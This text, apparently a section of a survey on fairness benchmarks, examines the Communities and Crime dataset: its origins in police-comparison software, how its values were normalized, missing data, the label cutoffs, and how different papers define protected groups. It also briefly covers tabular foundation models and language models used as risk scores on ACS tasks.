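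Kenfack and colleagues did not test the conjecture, which is about group-specific thresholds on TabPFNv2.5's scores. They compared FairTFM with ExpGrad, two pre-processing methods and FairPFN. FairTFM also uses a small network, so comparing it with TabPFNv2.5 mixes the effect of fairness training with a difference in model strength, which is the first error that Cruz and Hardt described. Kenfack and colleagues did isolate the effect of fairness training in one comparison, using an otherwise identical network trained without the fairness parts. At λ = 0.7, the two networks had very similar accuracy on ten tasks, and FairTFM had smaller gaps.

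TabPFNv2.5 was 2.6 points more accurate than XGBoost on these tasks, which have between 3,500 and 12,000 rows each. XGBoost ran with default settings, so tuning would narrow the difference. Still, the best known unconstrained model for small samples may no longer be an ensemble of trees, so a new test of the conjecture should start from the newer models. FairTFM's strongest claim is about settings the conjecture doesn't cover, where the decision-maker doesn't know a person's group or isn't allowed to use it.

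### Language models on ACS tasks

Researchers also use the ACS tasks to study how well language models judge probabilities. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) presents folktexts, a package that turns a survey row into a written description and asks a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000. The package uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answers as a risk score. Models trained to follow instructions were overconfident, while models without that training gave scores that were too uncertain. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tests language models on all five ACS tasks and many other tables, with no labeled examples in the prompt.

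These errors matter for fairness because threshold adjustment depends on good scores. A researcher with labeled data can correct overconfidence by moving the cutoffs, but no cutoff helps if the model ranks people badly. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) proposes a post-processing method for closed models, whose internals users cannot change. The researchers tested it on ACSIncome with five racial categories and four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, after removing race and sex from the descriptions. Unlike Cruz and Hardt's thresholds, their setup does not require knowing a person's race at the time of decision. All four models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to what current language models can do on these tasks.

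## Communities and Crime: how a police planning database became a benchmark

Michael Redmond of La Salle University and Alok Baveja of Rutgers University collected the Communities and Crime data on towns and cities for a program to help police departments learn from one another. The program did not predict crime, and they were not studying fairness.

### Software for comparing police departments

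In *Can Information Technology Enable Police Departments to Think Strategically?*, Baveja and Redmond compare police departments with businesses. A company's divisions tell each other what worked and what failed, but police departments rarely do. Lessons also transfer badly between very different places, and the most similar places may be far apart and unaware of each other. Baveja and Redmond worked with the police in Philadelphia and Camden, New Jersey, to build software that matched communities on their environment, police resources and crime.

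One of Camden's top matches was Hartford, Connecticut. Hartford had a higher rate of drug arrests but less murder and violent crime, so its drug enforcement might have been more effective, and Camden could ask about it. Another function found places with a similar environment and similar police resources but less crime. A "funding match" function helped departments argue for more funding. Hawthorne, California, could point to Yonkers, New York, which had a similar environment, almost twice as many police officers and a 60% lower rate of violent crime.

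These matches are only leads, because the data cannot show why Hartford or Yonkers had less crime. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), the FBI, which supplied the crime figures, considers it over-simplistic to use them to evaluate communities. A town with many visitors, for instance, has a high crime rate per resident, because the rate includes crimes involving visitors but is divided only by the number of residents.

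Redmond and Baveja described the software, by then named the Crime Similarity System, in *A data-driven software tool for enabling cooperative information sharing among police departments* (2002). In a test with human subjects, the software gave significantly better support than a conventional database. According to Fabris and colleagues, police officials and academics in criminal justice, geography and public policy helped choose the factors that make two communities similar.

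Redmond donated the data to the UCI repository in July 2009. The software had used each community's crime rate as a known fact, but in the repository's version, researchers predict it from the other columns. Police departments have little use for this prediction because they already know their crime rates, but the task suits tests of algorithms. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) explains that the dataset has many columns so that it can test algorithms that select or weight variables. Redmond included any attribute with a plausible connection to crime. After several requests, he released a second version in 2011 with the values in their original units.

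### What a row contains

The 2009 file has 1,994 rows and 128 columns. Five columns hold administrative information, such as the community's name and state, 122 are predictors, and the last is the target.

Ninety-nine of the predictors come from the 1990 census and cover income, education, family structure, housing, immigration, age and race. The other 23 come from the 1990 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) survey of police departments and include the number of officers, the police budget and the racial make-up of the force.

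The target is the number of violent crimes per 100,000 residents in 1995. Redmond added up the murders, rapes, robberies and assaults in the FBI's Uniform Crime Reports and divided by the FBI's population figure for the same year. The total includes only reported crimes, which may not be a good measure of crime.

The version in original units has 2,215 communities, including 221 without a value for the target. The smallest has 10,005 residents, the median has 22,792 and New York City has 7.3 million, but each community is one row. A model's average error on this data therefore mostly reflects its error on small towns. The rows are also spread unevenly across states, with 279 from California and 211 from New Jersey but only 46 from New York State.

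The features are five years older than the target, and the income figures are from 1989. A town that lost its main employer in 1992 would appear with its unemployment rate from before the loss and its crime rate from after it. Such changes cause some of the error of any model on this data.

### How the values became numbers between 0 and 1

Most fairness papers use the 2009 version, in which Redmond converted every predictor and the target to a scale from 0.00 to 1.00. He describes the method only briefly, but the summary statistics of the 2011 version make it possible to reconstruct the steps:

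1. Take the mean and standard deviation of the column.
2. Set every value more than three standard deviations above the mean to 1.00, and every value more than three below it to 0.00.
3. If no value lies that far out on one side, use the column's actual lowest or highest value as that end of the scale.
4. Spread the remaining values evenly between the two ends and round to two decimals.

For violent crime, the mean is 589 per 100,000 and the standard deviation is 615. The upper limit is

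$$589.1 + 3 \times 614.8 \approx 2{,}433$$

The lower limit would be negative, so the scale starts at the lowest actual value, 0. The normalized value is then the rate divided by 2,433, capped at 1.00.

| Community | Violent crimes per 100,000 | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 0 | 0.00 |
| Median | 374 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 589 | 0.24 |
| A rate at the upper limit | 2,433 | 1.00 |
| Highest rate | 4,877 | 1.00 |

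The median and mean match those the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists for the normalized column, which supports the reconstruction. The last two rows show that, because of the limit, a community with twice the violent crime of another can have the same value.

Each column has its own scale, so equal values in two columns do not mean equal quantities. The repository's documentation warns against comparing the columns for white and Black residents' income per person. The steps above give a range of $5,472 to about $35,600 for the first column and $0 to about $39,200 for the second. In a community with 0.30 in both columns, income per person is about $14,500 for white residents and about $11,800 for Black residents.

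According to the documentation, the scaling also roughly preserves ratios within a column, so that twice the population gives twice the value. This is true of violent crime, whose scale starts at zero, but not of columns whose scales start higher. The population scale starts at 10,005, so a town of 23,000 people has the value 0.02 and a town of 46,000 has 0.05. Rounding distorts the ratios further, because each step of 0.01 covers about 6,600 people. At least half of the communities have a population value of 0.00, 0.01 or 0.02.

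The limits can help a model, however. *Modelling Interactions in High-dimensional Data with Backtracking* (2012) compared seven prediction methods on the version in original units. The average squared error was about 5,580 for MARS, a flexible regression method, and about 0.4 for the others. MARS predicted enormous crime rates for New York or Los Angeles whenever either city was in the test set. On the normalized scale, both cities would have a population value of 1.00, the same as a city of 700,000, so such extreme predictions would be less likely.

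### Missing and doubtful values

The largest gap is in the police data. LEMAS covered every department with at least 100 officers but only a random sample of smaller ones, and most of the communities are small. As a result, 22 of the 23 police columns are blank for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities, or 84%.

Most researchers drop the columns with missing values, because dropping the rows would leave only 319 communities, mostly those with large police forces. Le Quy and colleagues removed all 25 columns with any missing value. That number matches the 22 police columns, the county and community codes, and a column for the income of people of "other" heritage, which is missing only one value. This leaves the benchmark with almost no information about police resources, one of the three things the original software compared.

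The remaining police column, LemasPctOfficDrugUn, gives the percentage of officers assigned to drug units. It has no missing values, although the number of officers in drug units and the total number of officers are both missing for the same 1,675 communities. Its median is zero. Most likely, someone entered a zero wherever the survey had no answer.

The 2011 version supports this. The average of the column over all 2,215 communities is 0.98%. If the 1,872 communities without police data are all zeros, the average for the other 343 is

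$$\frac{0.98 \times 2{,}215}{343} \approx 6.3\%$$

That is plausible, because the surveyed departments had on average 26 of their 499 officers in drug units, or about 5%.

The usual cleaning rule, deleting every column with missing values, removes the 22 police columns with visible blanks but keeps the drug-unit column, where missing values appear as zeros. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Comparison of Regression Functions* (2025), a statistics paper outside fairness research, had 99 predictors left after applying this rule. Removing the 22 police columns and an income column with one blank from the original 122 leaves 99, so the drug-unit column probably stayed in. That column has a correlation of 0.35 with violent crime, part of which may come from the zeros, since they mostly mark towns with small police forces.

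The benchmark omits some communities because states disagreed about how to count rapes. A community without a rape count has no valid total for violent crime, so Redmond left it out. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, many of these communities were in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. The larger 2011 version has 214 communities from those three states and lacks a rape count for 208 communities in all, so the benchmark probably includes few of the 214 and gives models little data from the upper Midwest. Le Quy and colleagues count 46 states in the benchmark, while the 2011 version lists 47 states and the District of Columbia, which suggests that two states were dropped entirely.

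Some of the crime rates may also be wrong, because they depend on the FBI's population figures. *Modelling Interactions in High-dimensional Data with Backtracking* found several of these figures suspect. If the FBI listed a town of 20,000 people as having 16,000, its crime rate would come out 25% too high. The paper removed every community whose census and FBI populations differed by a factor of more than 1.25. With rows lacking a target also removed, 1,903 communities remained, 91 fewer than in the benchmark. The normalized file still contains those 91 but not the FBI populations, so a researcher who has only that file cannot repeat the check.

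### The target and what predicts it

Most communities have little violent crime, and a few have a lot. On the normalized scale, 904 of the 1,994 communities are at or below 0.133, or about 325 violent crimes per 100,000 people, and only 107 are above 0.733. The repository lists 15 equal intervals. The highest contains 50 communities, compared with 14 in the interval below it, because it includes every community with a rate above the limit of 2,433.

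The table shows how strongly some of the predictors correlate with the target. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Column | Meaning | Correlation with violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| PctIlleg | Share of children whose parents never married | 0.74 |
| PctKids2Par | Share of children in two-parent households | −0.74 |
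| racePctWhite | Share of residents who are white | −0.68 |
| racepctblack | Share of residents who are Black | 0.63 |
| pctWPubAsst | Share of households with public assistance income | 0.57 |
| PctPopUnderPov | Share of residents below the poverty level | 0.52 |
| medIncome | Median household income | −0.42 |
| LemasSwFTPerPop | Police officers per 100,000 residents | 0.15 |

Squaring a column's correlation with crime gives the proportion of the variation in crime that a linear fit on that column alone accounts for. This is about 55% for either of the family columns and 40% for the share of Black residents. These figures describe differences between places, so they do not show which residents commit crimes or suffer from them.

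The strongest predictors are also closely connected with race. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of which columns depend directly on which others, and it linked the two family columns directly to both the high-crime label and the communities' racial make-up. Deleting the race columns therefore leaves much of the information about race in the data, as with zip codes in lending.

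Together the columns predict crime fairly well. *Modelling Interactions in High-dimensional Data with Backtracking* scaled the target so that always guessing the average would give a squared error of about 1. Over 200 random splits of the data, the average error was 0.41 for a linear model with automatic variable selection and 0.36 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. These models account for roughly 60% of the variation in crime rates. Because linear models do nearly as well as more complex ones, the dataset is convenient for fairness methods that only work with linear models.

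### Predicting a rate

Many researchers use the file as Redmond set it up, with the crime rate as a number to predict. Fairness criteria for yes-or-no predictions have to be adapted to this setup. Demographic parity, for example, usually compares the share of positive predictions in each group, so a simple version for numeric predictions compares the average prediction instead.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) used this version to compare majority-white communities with the rest. The average predictions of an ordinary linear regression differed by 0.34 on the normalized scale, or about 820 violent crimes per 100,000 by the conversion above. That gap is larger than the average rate for all communities. The paper then selected the linear model with the smallest gap among those whose training error was within 1%, 5% or 10% of the best. These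 models had smaller gaps and similar errors on the test data.

The error rates also have counterparts. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) uses two measures from earlier work. The first, which corresponds to the false positive rate, is the difference between two groups in the model's average overestimate, counting only the cases it overestimates. The second, which corresponds to the false negative rate, is the same for underestimates. If a model overestimates by 200 crimes on average in one group of communities and by 120 in the other, the first measure is 80.

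Even the papers that predict the rate itself use different rows and columns, so their errors are not directly comparable. The *Moral Framework* paper uses 101 features and removes communities without a known target. It probably began with the 2011 version, because every community in the 2009 version has a known target. The ready-made copy in the R package fairml has 1,969 communities and 104 variables. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) keeps all 1,994 communities but only 72 predictors, after removing its ten protected attributes and other columns tied directly to race or immigration.

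### Cutting the rate into high and low

Other researchers turn the target into a yes-or-no label so they can use methods built for Adult or ACSIncome. They then have to decide what crime rate counts as high, much as Kohavi and Becker had to choose an income threshold.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, labeled a community high-crime if its rate was above the 70th percentile, because they thought it most natural to predict the highest rates. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) uses the same threshold. Le Quy and colleagues cite Kearns and colleagues for their threshold but set it at 0.7 on the normalized scale, which is very different from the 70th percentile. *Machine-Learning-Assisted Comparison of Regression Functions* splits the communities at the median to create two differing samples for a statistical test, not to train a classifier.

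| Cut | Violent crimes per 100,000 | Share labeled high-crime | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 374 | About 50% | *Machine-Learning-Assisted Comparison of Regression Functions* |
| 70th percentile | About 670 | About 30% | Kearns and colleagues, *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* |
| 0.7 on the normalized scale | About 1,700 | 6.1% | Le Quy and colleagues |

Le Quy and colleagues seem to have mistaken a percentile for a value. The 70th percentile is a better cutoff for a benchmark than theirs, which labels only 122 communities high-crime. With their cutoff, a model that predicts low crime everywhere is 94% accurate, and a test set with a fifth of the rows would have about 24 high-crime communities, far too few to compare true positive rates between groups. With the 70th percentile, the same model is about 70% accurate, and the test set would have about 120 high-crime communities.

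The positive label is also unfavorable here, unlike in the income datasets. The harmful error is therefore a false positive, which marks a community as more dangerous than it is, rather than a false negative, which in ACSIncome denies someone a favorable prediction. Kearns and colleagues measured false positive rates for this reason.

They trained linear classifiers on all 122 features under different limits on unfairness, measured in the worst-treated subgroup their algorithm could find. The error was about 12% with the loosest limits and about 21% with no measurable unfairness, compared with about 30% for the constant model. They measured these errors on the same 1,994 communities they had used for training. With so many features and so few rows, errors on new communities would probably be higher.

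### Why fair regression papers keep using it

Fabris and colleagues found 26 fairness articles that use Communities and Crime, and ten of them are about regression. Their list for COMPAS, the criminal defendant data, has one regression paper among dozens. COMPAS and Adult have yes-or-no outcomes, so researchers with new methods for predicting numbers had few public datasets to choose from. In an early use of Communities and Crime, *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) trained models to predict the amount of violent crime, with communities' racial make-up as the protected attribute.

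The dataset's protected attributes are also unusual because there are many of them and they are recorded as percentages or averages. Kearns and colleagues acknowledged that larger and more recent datasets existed but chose this one mainly for these attributes, which allow the very large number of subgroups their method needed. The percentages also suit methods for continuous protected attributes, which would otherwise have to rely on age.

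The dataset's small size helps methods that need a lot of computation. A method that stores a number for every pair of rows needs only about four million numbers. But the small size also makes results noisier. The 2026 paper on mean demographic parity had to divide the 1,994 communities into two training samples of 600 and validation and test sets of 397 each, and it repeated the experiment with five random splits.

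Researchers now use the dataset partly out of habit too, as they did with Adult. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) tests its method on Communities and Crime and on a file of law students' grades because its main competitor, an earlier method, was tested on both. This makes the comparison fair to the older method, but it also means that which new methods look best still depends on a 1990 census and a 1995 crime count. ACSIncome is an alternative, and Störck and colleagues have already used it for regression.

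## Who counts as the protected group in Communities and Crime

Each row of Communities and Crime describes a town, which has no race, sex or age of its own. The dataset gives the shares of residents who are Black, White, Asian and Hispanic, so researchers who want to compare groups have to decide which towns count as protected. Under one paper's rule, a protected town can be 97% White, while other papers require it to be at least half Black.

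### The rules in use

Several papers use only the share of Black residents: *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016), *Discriminatory Transfer* (2017), *Demonstrating Rosa* (2020), *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) and the paper by Le Quy and colleagues. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* compare majority-White communities with the rest, and *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) compares the White share with the other shares. Jiang and Nachum's *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) and *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) apply cutoffs to four race columns at once. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* compares columns that turn out to hold incomes. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), *Preventing Fairness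 Gerrymandering* and *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* keep the percentages as continuous values.

| Paper | Protected communities | Size, out of 1,994 |
|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 0.06 or more in the normalized column for share Black | 1,038 |
| *Demonstrating Rosa* | Top quarter by share Black | About 500 |
| *Discriminatory Transfer* | Share Black above "50%", probably on the normalized scale | – |
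| *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* | Black-majority | At most 242, if the shares are true percentages |
| *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* | At least 50% Black | At most 242, if the shares are true percentages |
| *A Moral Framework* | Black, Hispanic and Asian shares add up to more than 50% | – |
| *Characterizing Fairness* | Majority non-White | – |
| *Fair Normalizing Flows* | A fifth of the White share is smaller than the share of Black, Asian and Hispanic residents | – |
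| Jiang and Nachum | Eight groups: above and below the median share of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic residents | About 1,000 in each |
| *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* | 16 groups: every combination of high and low on the same four columns, cut at 0.2 | – |
| *A Convex Framework* | blackPerCap higher than four similar columns | 227 |
| *Attainability and Optimality* | No groups: share Black as a number | All |
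| *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* | No fixed groups: 18 numeric attributes | All |
| *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity* | No groups: a profile of ten numbers | All |

### What 0.06 means

Le Quy and colleagues took the 0.06 rule from papers published in 2012 and 2013. They describe it as a threshold on the percentage of residents who are African American, so a reader could easily take it to mean 6%. But the column holds normalized values, on a scale from zero to three standard deviations above the mean. The version in original units, also from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, gives a mean of 9.34% and a standard deviation of 14.25, so the top of the scale is

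$$9.34 + 3 \times 14.25 \approx 52.1\%$$

and 0.06 corresponds to about 3.1% Black. Because Redmond rounded to two decimals, the value 0.06 covers everything from about 2.9% to 3.4%. The median community in the original units is 2.87% Black, which becomes 0.06 after scaling and rounding. The threshold is simply the median of the column.

The protected group must include the communities at exactly 0.06, because it has 1,038 members and at most half the file, or 997 communities, can have values above 0.06. The real cutoff is therefore about 2.9% Black. Black people were about 12% of the US population in 1990, so the rule counts a town as "Black" even if its Black share is only about a quarter of the national figure. In a town of median size, with 22,792 residents, 2.9% is about 660 people.

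The survey then reports that 115 of the 122 high-crime communities (94.3%) are "dominated" by Black residents. That word is unjustified, because the rule guarantees only that each of the 115 is at least about 2.9% Black.

The mean and standard deviation also limit how many communities could be majority Black. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, states that at most 1/(1 + k²) of any set of values can lie k or more standard deviations above the mean. A share of 50% is 2.85 standard deviations above the mean here, so

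$$\frac{1}{1 + 2.85^2} \approx 11\%$$

of communities at most can be half Black or more. That is 242 of the 2,215 communities in the larger version, which includes all 1,994 in the benchmark. At least 796 of the 1,038 "Black" communities therefore have a non-Black majority.

Race and the crime label are still linked. About 11% of the communities in the "Black" group are high-crime, compared with 0.7% of the others (7 of 956). If the label were unrelated to the grouping, about 64 of the 122 high-crime communities would fall in the "Black" group, not 115. The survey's figures show that very few communities with high reported crime are almost entirely non-Black, but not how many have a Black majority.

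The survey also reports that Black residents dominate 92.4% of the communities where fewer than "50%" of children live with two parents, and 55.6% of the rest. These figures cannot both be right, because the overall share would have to lie between them, and under the 0.06 rule it is 52.1%. The "50%" is another normalized value, and corresponds to about 64% of children.

Splitting communities at the median has the practical merit of producing two groups of nearly equal size, so the average for each is as precise as the dataset's 1,994 rows allow. Researchers who use this split should call the groups "above and below the median share of Black residents".

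### Where 0.5 is not half

The same scale affects rules that appear to require a majority. The table shows the percentage that a normalized value represents in each of the four race columns, calculated from the summary statistics in original units.

| Column | Median community | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share Black | 2.9% | 10% | 26% | 52% or more |
| Share White | 90.4% | 48% | 67% | 99.6% |
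| Share Asian | 1.2% | 3% | 8% | 16% or more |
| Share Hispanic | 2.2% | 10% | 26% | 52% or more |

*Discriminatory Transfer* defines a community as African American if its African American share is above 50%. This cutoff is probably 0.5 on the dataset's normalized scale, which corresponds to a population that is about 26% Black. The paper also labels communities by whether their crime rate is above 50%, which makes sense only on the normalized scale because the original rate is the number of crimes per 100,000 residents. Its cutoffs for population (0.05) and median income (0.25) are normalized too.

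New York City, for example, was about 29% Black in 1990 and had over two million Black residents, more than any other US city. A rule that requires an actual Black majority puts it in the unprotected group, along with towns that have almost no Black residents, while a threshold of 0.5 on the normalized column puts it in the protected group.

*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* applies the same cutoff to all four columns, marking a share as high if it is at least 0.2 and low otherwise. On the normalized file, this cutoff corresponds to a different percentage of residents in each column. A community counts as "high" for Asian residents at about 3%, but it can be 45% White and still count as "low" for White residents.

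*Demonstrating Rosa* uses the top quarter, which avoids this problem because communities rank in the same order on either scale. But the top quarter does not isolate majority-Black communities either. The file has at most 242 of them, so more than half of the roughly 500 communities in the top quarter are not majority-Black.

### Several racial groups at once

Whether a community is "majority non-White" depends on how Hispanic residents are counted. They can be of any race, so the dataset's White, Black, Asian and Hispanic shares overlap. Averaged over all communities, the shares are 84.0% White, 9.3% Black, 2.7% Asian and 8.0% Hispanic, which adds up to 104%. *A Moral Framework* adds the Black, Hispanic and Asian shares and treats a community as protected if the sum is above 50%. A town where 90% of residents are Hispanic and most residents reported their race as White is majority non-White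 by this sum, but majority White by the column for White residents. A paper that says only "majority White" could mean either, and the choice changes which group many towns in Texas and California belong to.

The sum works only in original units. In the normalized file, a town with 8% Asian residents has a value of 0.5 in that column alone, so a little over 8% would count as a "majority". As the previous section explained, *A Moral Framework* probably used the version in original units, which avoids this problem.

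*Fair Normalizing Flows* treats a community as protected if the White share divided by five is smaller than the share of Black, Asian and Hispanic residents. If those three shares are added and nobody is counted twice, the rule covers any community less than about 83% White. On the normalized columns, a community at the median of all four falls exactly at the threshold, because 0.85 divided by five is 0.17, and 0.06, 0.07 and 0.04 also add up to 0.17. The factor of five may therefore have been chosen to make the two groups similar in size. The paper also keeps the White share as one of only six features, so its model has direct access to a large part of the protected attribute.

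Jiang and Nachum split each of the four race columns at its median, which gives eight overlapping groups. Every community belongs to four of them. For example, one community may be above the median for Black, Asian and Hispanic residents and below it for White residents. Some of the medians are low, so a town that is 1.3% Asian is in the high-Asian group.

Their results show how hard it is for a model to be fair to such groups. They labeled a community high-crime if its crime rate was above the 70th percentile, and compared ordinary logistic regression with three fairness methods: post-processing, adding the fairness constraints to training as penalties, and their own method, which gives some training rows more weight than others.

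| Method | Error, demographic parity | Violation | Error, equal opportunity | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11.6% | 0.42 | 11.6% | 0.55 |
| Post-processing | 32.1% | 0.07 | 17.6% | 0.06 |
| Penalties in training | 28.5% | 0.05 | 28.5% | 0.09 |
| Reweighted rows | 30.1% | 0.01 | 26.9% | 0.08 |

A model that predicts low crime everywhere satisfies demographic parity perfectly and is wrong about 30% of the time. All three methods ended up about as inaccurate as this constant model, and even the lowest demographic parity violation in the table is worse than the constant model's, which is zero. For equal opportunity, by contrast, post-processing removed most of the violation and stayed far more accurate than the constant model.

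Jiang and Nachum's method assumes that the recorded labels are a biased version of true labels that satisfy the fairness criterion, an assumption that is doubtful for these groups. Under demographic parity, it means that communities above and below the median share of Black residents are equally likely to be truly high-crime, and that the recorded difference is entirely due to bias. Reported crime depends partly on how police work, but few criminologists would attribute all of the difference to that.

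In the same experiment, removing the race columns raised the ordinary model's error from 11.6% to 14.8% but reduced the parity violation only from 0.42 to 0.40. The other columns, such as family structure and poverty, contain nearly all the information that produces the violation.

### An income column read as a population share

The June 2017 version of *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* describes its two groups in an appendix. The researchers treat the column blackPerCap as the share of residents who are Black, and sort communities by whether its value exceeds those in the matching columns for White, Native American, Asian and Hispanic residents. But the UCI Machine Learning Repository defines blackPerCap as the per capita income of African Americans, and the other four columns also hold incomes. The column for the Black share of the population is racepctblack.

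If the researchers' code matches the appendix, the protected group consists of places where Black residents have relatively high incomes. Even that description is too generous, because the normalized income columns are not comparable with one another. An invented community shows what can happen:

| Residents | Income per person | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|
| White | $15,000 | 0.32 |
| Black | $13,700 | 0.35 |
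| Asian | $12,250 | 0.28 |
| Native American | $9,900 | 0.17 |
| Hispanic | $9,700 | 0.34 |

The Black value is the highest of the five, so this community is in the protected group, although its White residents earn more. It would be in the group whether 1% or 80% of its residents were Black. A town with only a few Black households can end up in the group almost by chance, because the average depends on those few incomes. This is also why average Black income ranges from $0 to $212,120 across communities, compared with $5,472 to $68,850 for White residents.

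The mistake could reverse the direction of the comparison. Communities with a larger share of Black residents have more violent crime, but communities where Black residents have higher incomes have less (correlation −0.28). A group of communities chosen by Black residents' income may well have less violent crime than average, and a method that protects this group would then be correcting a gap that already favors it.

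The error may also be only in the text. The smaller group has 227 communities, about 11% of the file. If the code compared the normalized population shares instead, a town with only Black and White residents would join the group at about 29% Black. A group of this size is equally plausible under that rule and the income rule, so the size doesn't show which one the code used.

The interpretation of the paper's results depends on how the groups were defined. On this dataset, error rose steadily as the fairness constraint tightened, and it rose in much the same way whether the paper measured fairness for groups or for pairs of individual communities. If the groups were based on income, those curves would not measure racial fairness. The curves also drew on little data, because the fairness penalty compared only 454 random pairs of communities, twice the number of communities in the smaller group,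 out of about 401,000 possible pairs.

Kearns, Neel and Roth, three of the paper's eight researchers, also wrote *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* later that year, and may have carried the misreading over. That paper refers to columns with the "percentage or per-capita representation of multiple racial groups". It uses 18 protected attributes, including the share of residents who do not speak English well. The file has exactly 18 columns on race and language if one counts the four population shares, six incomes by race, six columns on the race of police officers and two on language. If those are the 18, a third of the attributes are incomes, and the "subgroups" the algorithm protects include places defined by how much their Asian or Hispanic residents earn, which are legitimate groups to study but not racial groups.

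### Keeping the percentages as numbers

All of the cutoffs so far separate some similar places and group some very different ones together. Under the 0.06 rule, a town that is 2.7% Black and one that is 3% Black are in opposite groups, but the 3% town is in the same group as one that is 96.7% Black, the highest share in the file. Using the share itself, instead of dividing places into groups, removes the cutoff. *Attainability and Optimality* does this with the share of Black residents alone, and some methods can handle two attributes together, such as the share of Black residents and the share born abroad.

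The most detailed version so far is the profile that Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel used in July 2026. It has ten numbers per community: the four race and ethnicity shares, four age shares, the share born abroad and the share who do not speak English well. Their measure of unfairness, DPVar, is

$$\text{DPVar} = \text{Var}_A\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid A]\big)$$

Here A is the profile and f(X) is the predicted crime rate. DPVar is the variance, across profiles, of the average prediction for communities with each profile. If there were only two profiles, equally common, with average predictions of 300 and 500, the overall average would be 400, each profile would be 100 away from it, and DPVar would be 100², or 10,000. DPVar is zero only if every profile has the same average prediction.

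In the real file, almost every community has its own profile, so too few communities share a profile to average their predictions. The researchers instead train a second model to estimate the average prediction from the profile, and adjust the two models together. An older approach evaluates the average on a grid of values, which is impossible here because 18 values for each of ten numbers would give about 3.6 trillion points. To include that approach in the comparison, they had to compress the ten numbers to two, which kept 64% of the variation on average.

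Their two methods gave some of the lowest errors for a given DPVar over most of the range. An existing penalty that captures only linear relationships did about as well, so the added complexity of their methods helped little on this dataset. A method that penalized only how well a linear formula could predict the output from the profile reached the lowest DPVar but lost much more accuracy.

Numeric attributes have limits of their own in this file:

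- The normalized column stops at 52% Black. A town that is 55% Black and one that is 95% Black both have the value 1.00, so a "continuous" attribute cannot tell them apart. The version in original units avoids this.
- Half of all communities are less than 2.9% Black. A measure that averages over communities therefore gives a lot of weight to differences among places with almost no Black residents.
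- The columns overlap. Three of the four age shares cover ages 12 to 21, 12 to 29 and 16 to 24, so the profile counts many of the same young people three times.
- Equalized odds is hard to check. It compares communities with the same true crime rate, and *A Convex Framework* points out that with a numeric target each true value may occur only once.

Age shares are also hard to interpret as protected attributes. US employment law protects older workers, but a town with many residents aged 12 to 21 is often a college town, and nobody has shown that such towns need protection from crime predictions. The age columns correlate only weakly with violent crime (0.06 to 0.15), so requiring equal predictions for towns with different age shares changes little.

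A numeric attribute also makes results harder to explain. A police chief can check the claim that majority-Black towns get predictions 800 crimes higher, but not a DPVar of 0.02. A researcher can report both by training with the numeric attribute and then showing average predictions for several bands of the population share.

### Comparing a town with its counterpart

Some researchers study what would happen if a community's racial make-up were different. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* estimates each community's propensity score, the probability that it is Black-majority given 48 attributes that correlate strongly with both race and crime. Researchers use such scores to compare communities that are alike in other respects.

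*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* instead matches all communities in one group to counterparts in the other, minimizing the total squared distance between matched pairs. A model is fair in this sense if it gives each community the same prediction as its counterpart. The method does not require a causal diagram, but its causal interpretation depends on the assumption that nothing else in the data causes the protected attribute. According to the paper, this is typical of fairness problems because race, sex and age usually have no observable causes.

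Treating race as fixed before the other attributes is reasonable for a person but doubtful for a town, because a town's share of Black residents depends on who could afford to move there, who found work there and whom landlords and lenders kept out. The dataset includes rents, house prices and employment. Matching a Black-majority town with a White-majority town that has the same rents and poverty rate therefore holds constant some of the things that segregation has shaped.

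The paper also proves that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, there is always a matching under which it is counterfactually fair. Someone could therefore choose the matching afterwards to make a model look fair. The same risk applies to every rule in this section, because someone could choose the cutoff for a protected town after seeing the results.

### Fair to towns, unfair to residents

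Fairness between communities can matter in its own right. *A Convex Framework* gives the example of police departments assigning officers by predicted crime, where the predictions could be much better for violent White communities than for violent non-White ones. *A Moral Framework* adds that predictions might affect property values and business investment. These decisions apply to a whole community, so a biased prediction harms everyone who lives there.

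But anti-discrimination law mostly protects people, and equal predictions for towns do not imply equal treatment of their residents. Suppose a model predicts 600 violent crimes per 100,000 residents for two towns of 20,000 people, one with a Black majority and one with a White majority. A state agency therefore gives each town 40 officers. The two predictions are identical, so demographic parity holds exactly. Each police department then decides where to send its officers:

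| Neighborhoods | Residents | Officers | Officers per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, Black | 12,000 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Town 1, White | 8,000 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Town 2, Black | 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Town 2, White | 19,000 | 35 | 1.8 |

Across both towns, there are 2.7 officers per 1,000 Black residents and 1.7 per 1,000 White residents. The file has one row per town, so no fairness metric computed on it could detect this difference.

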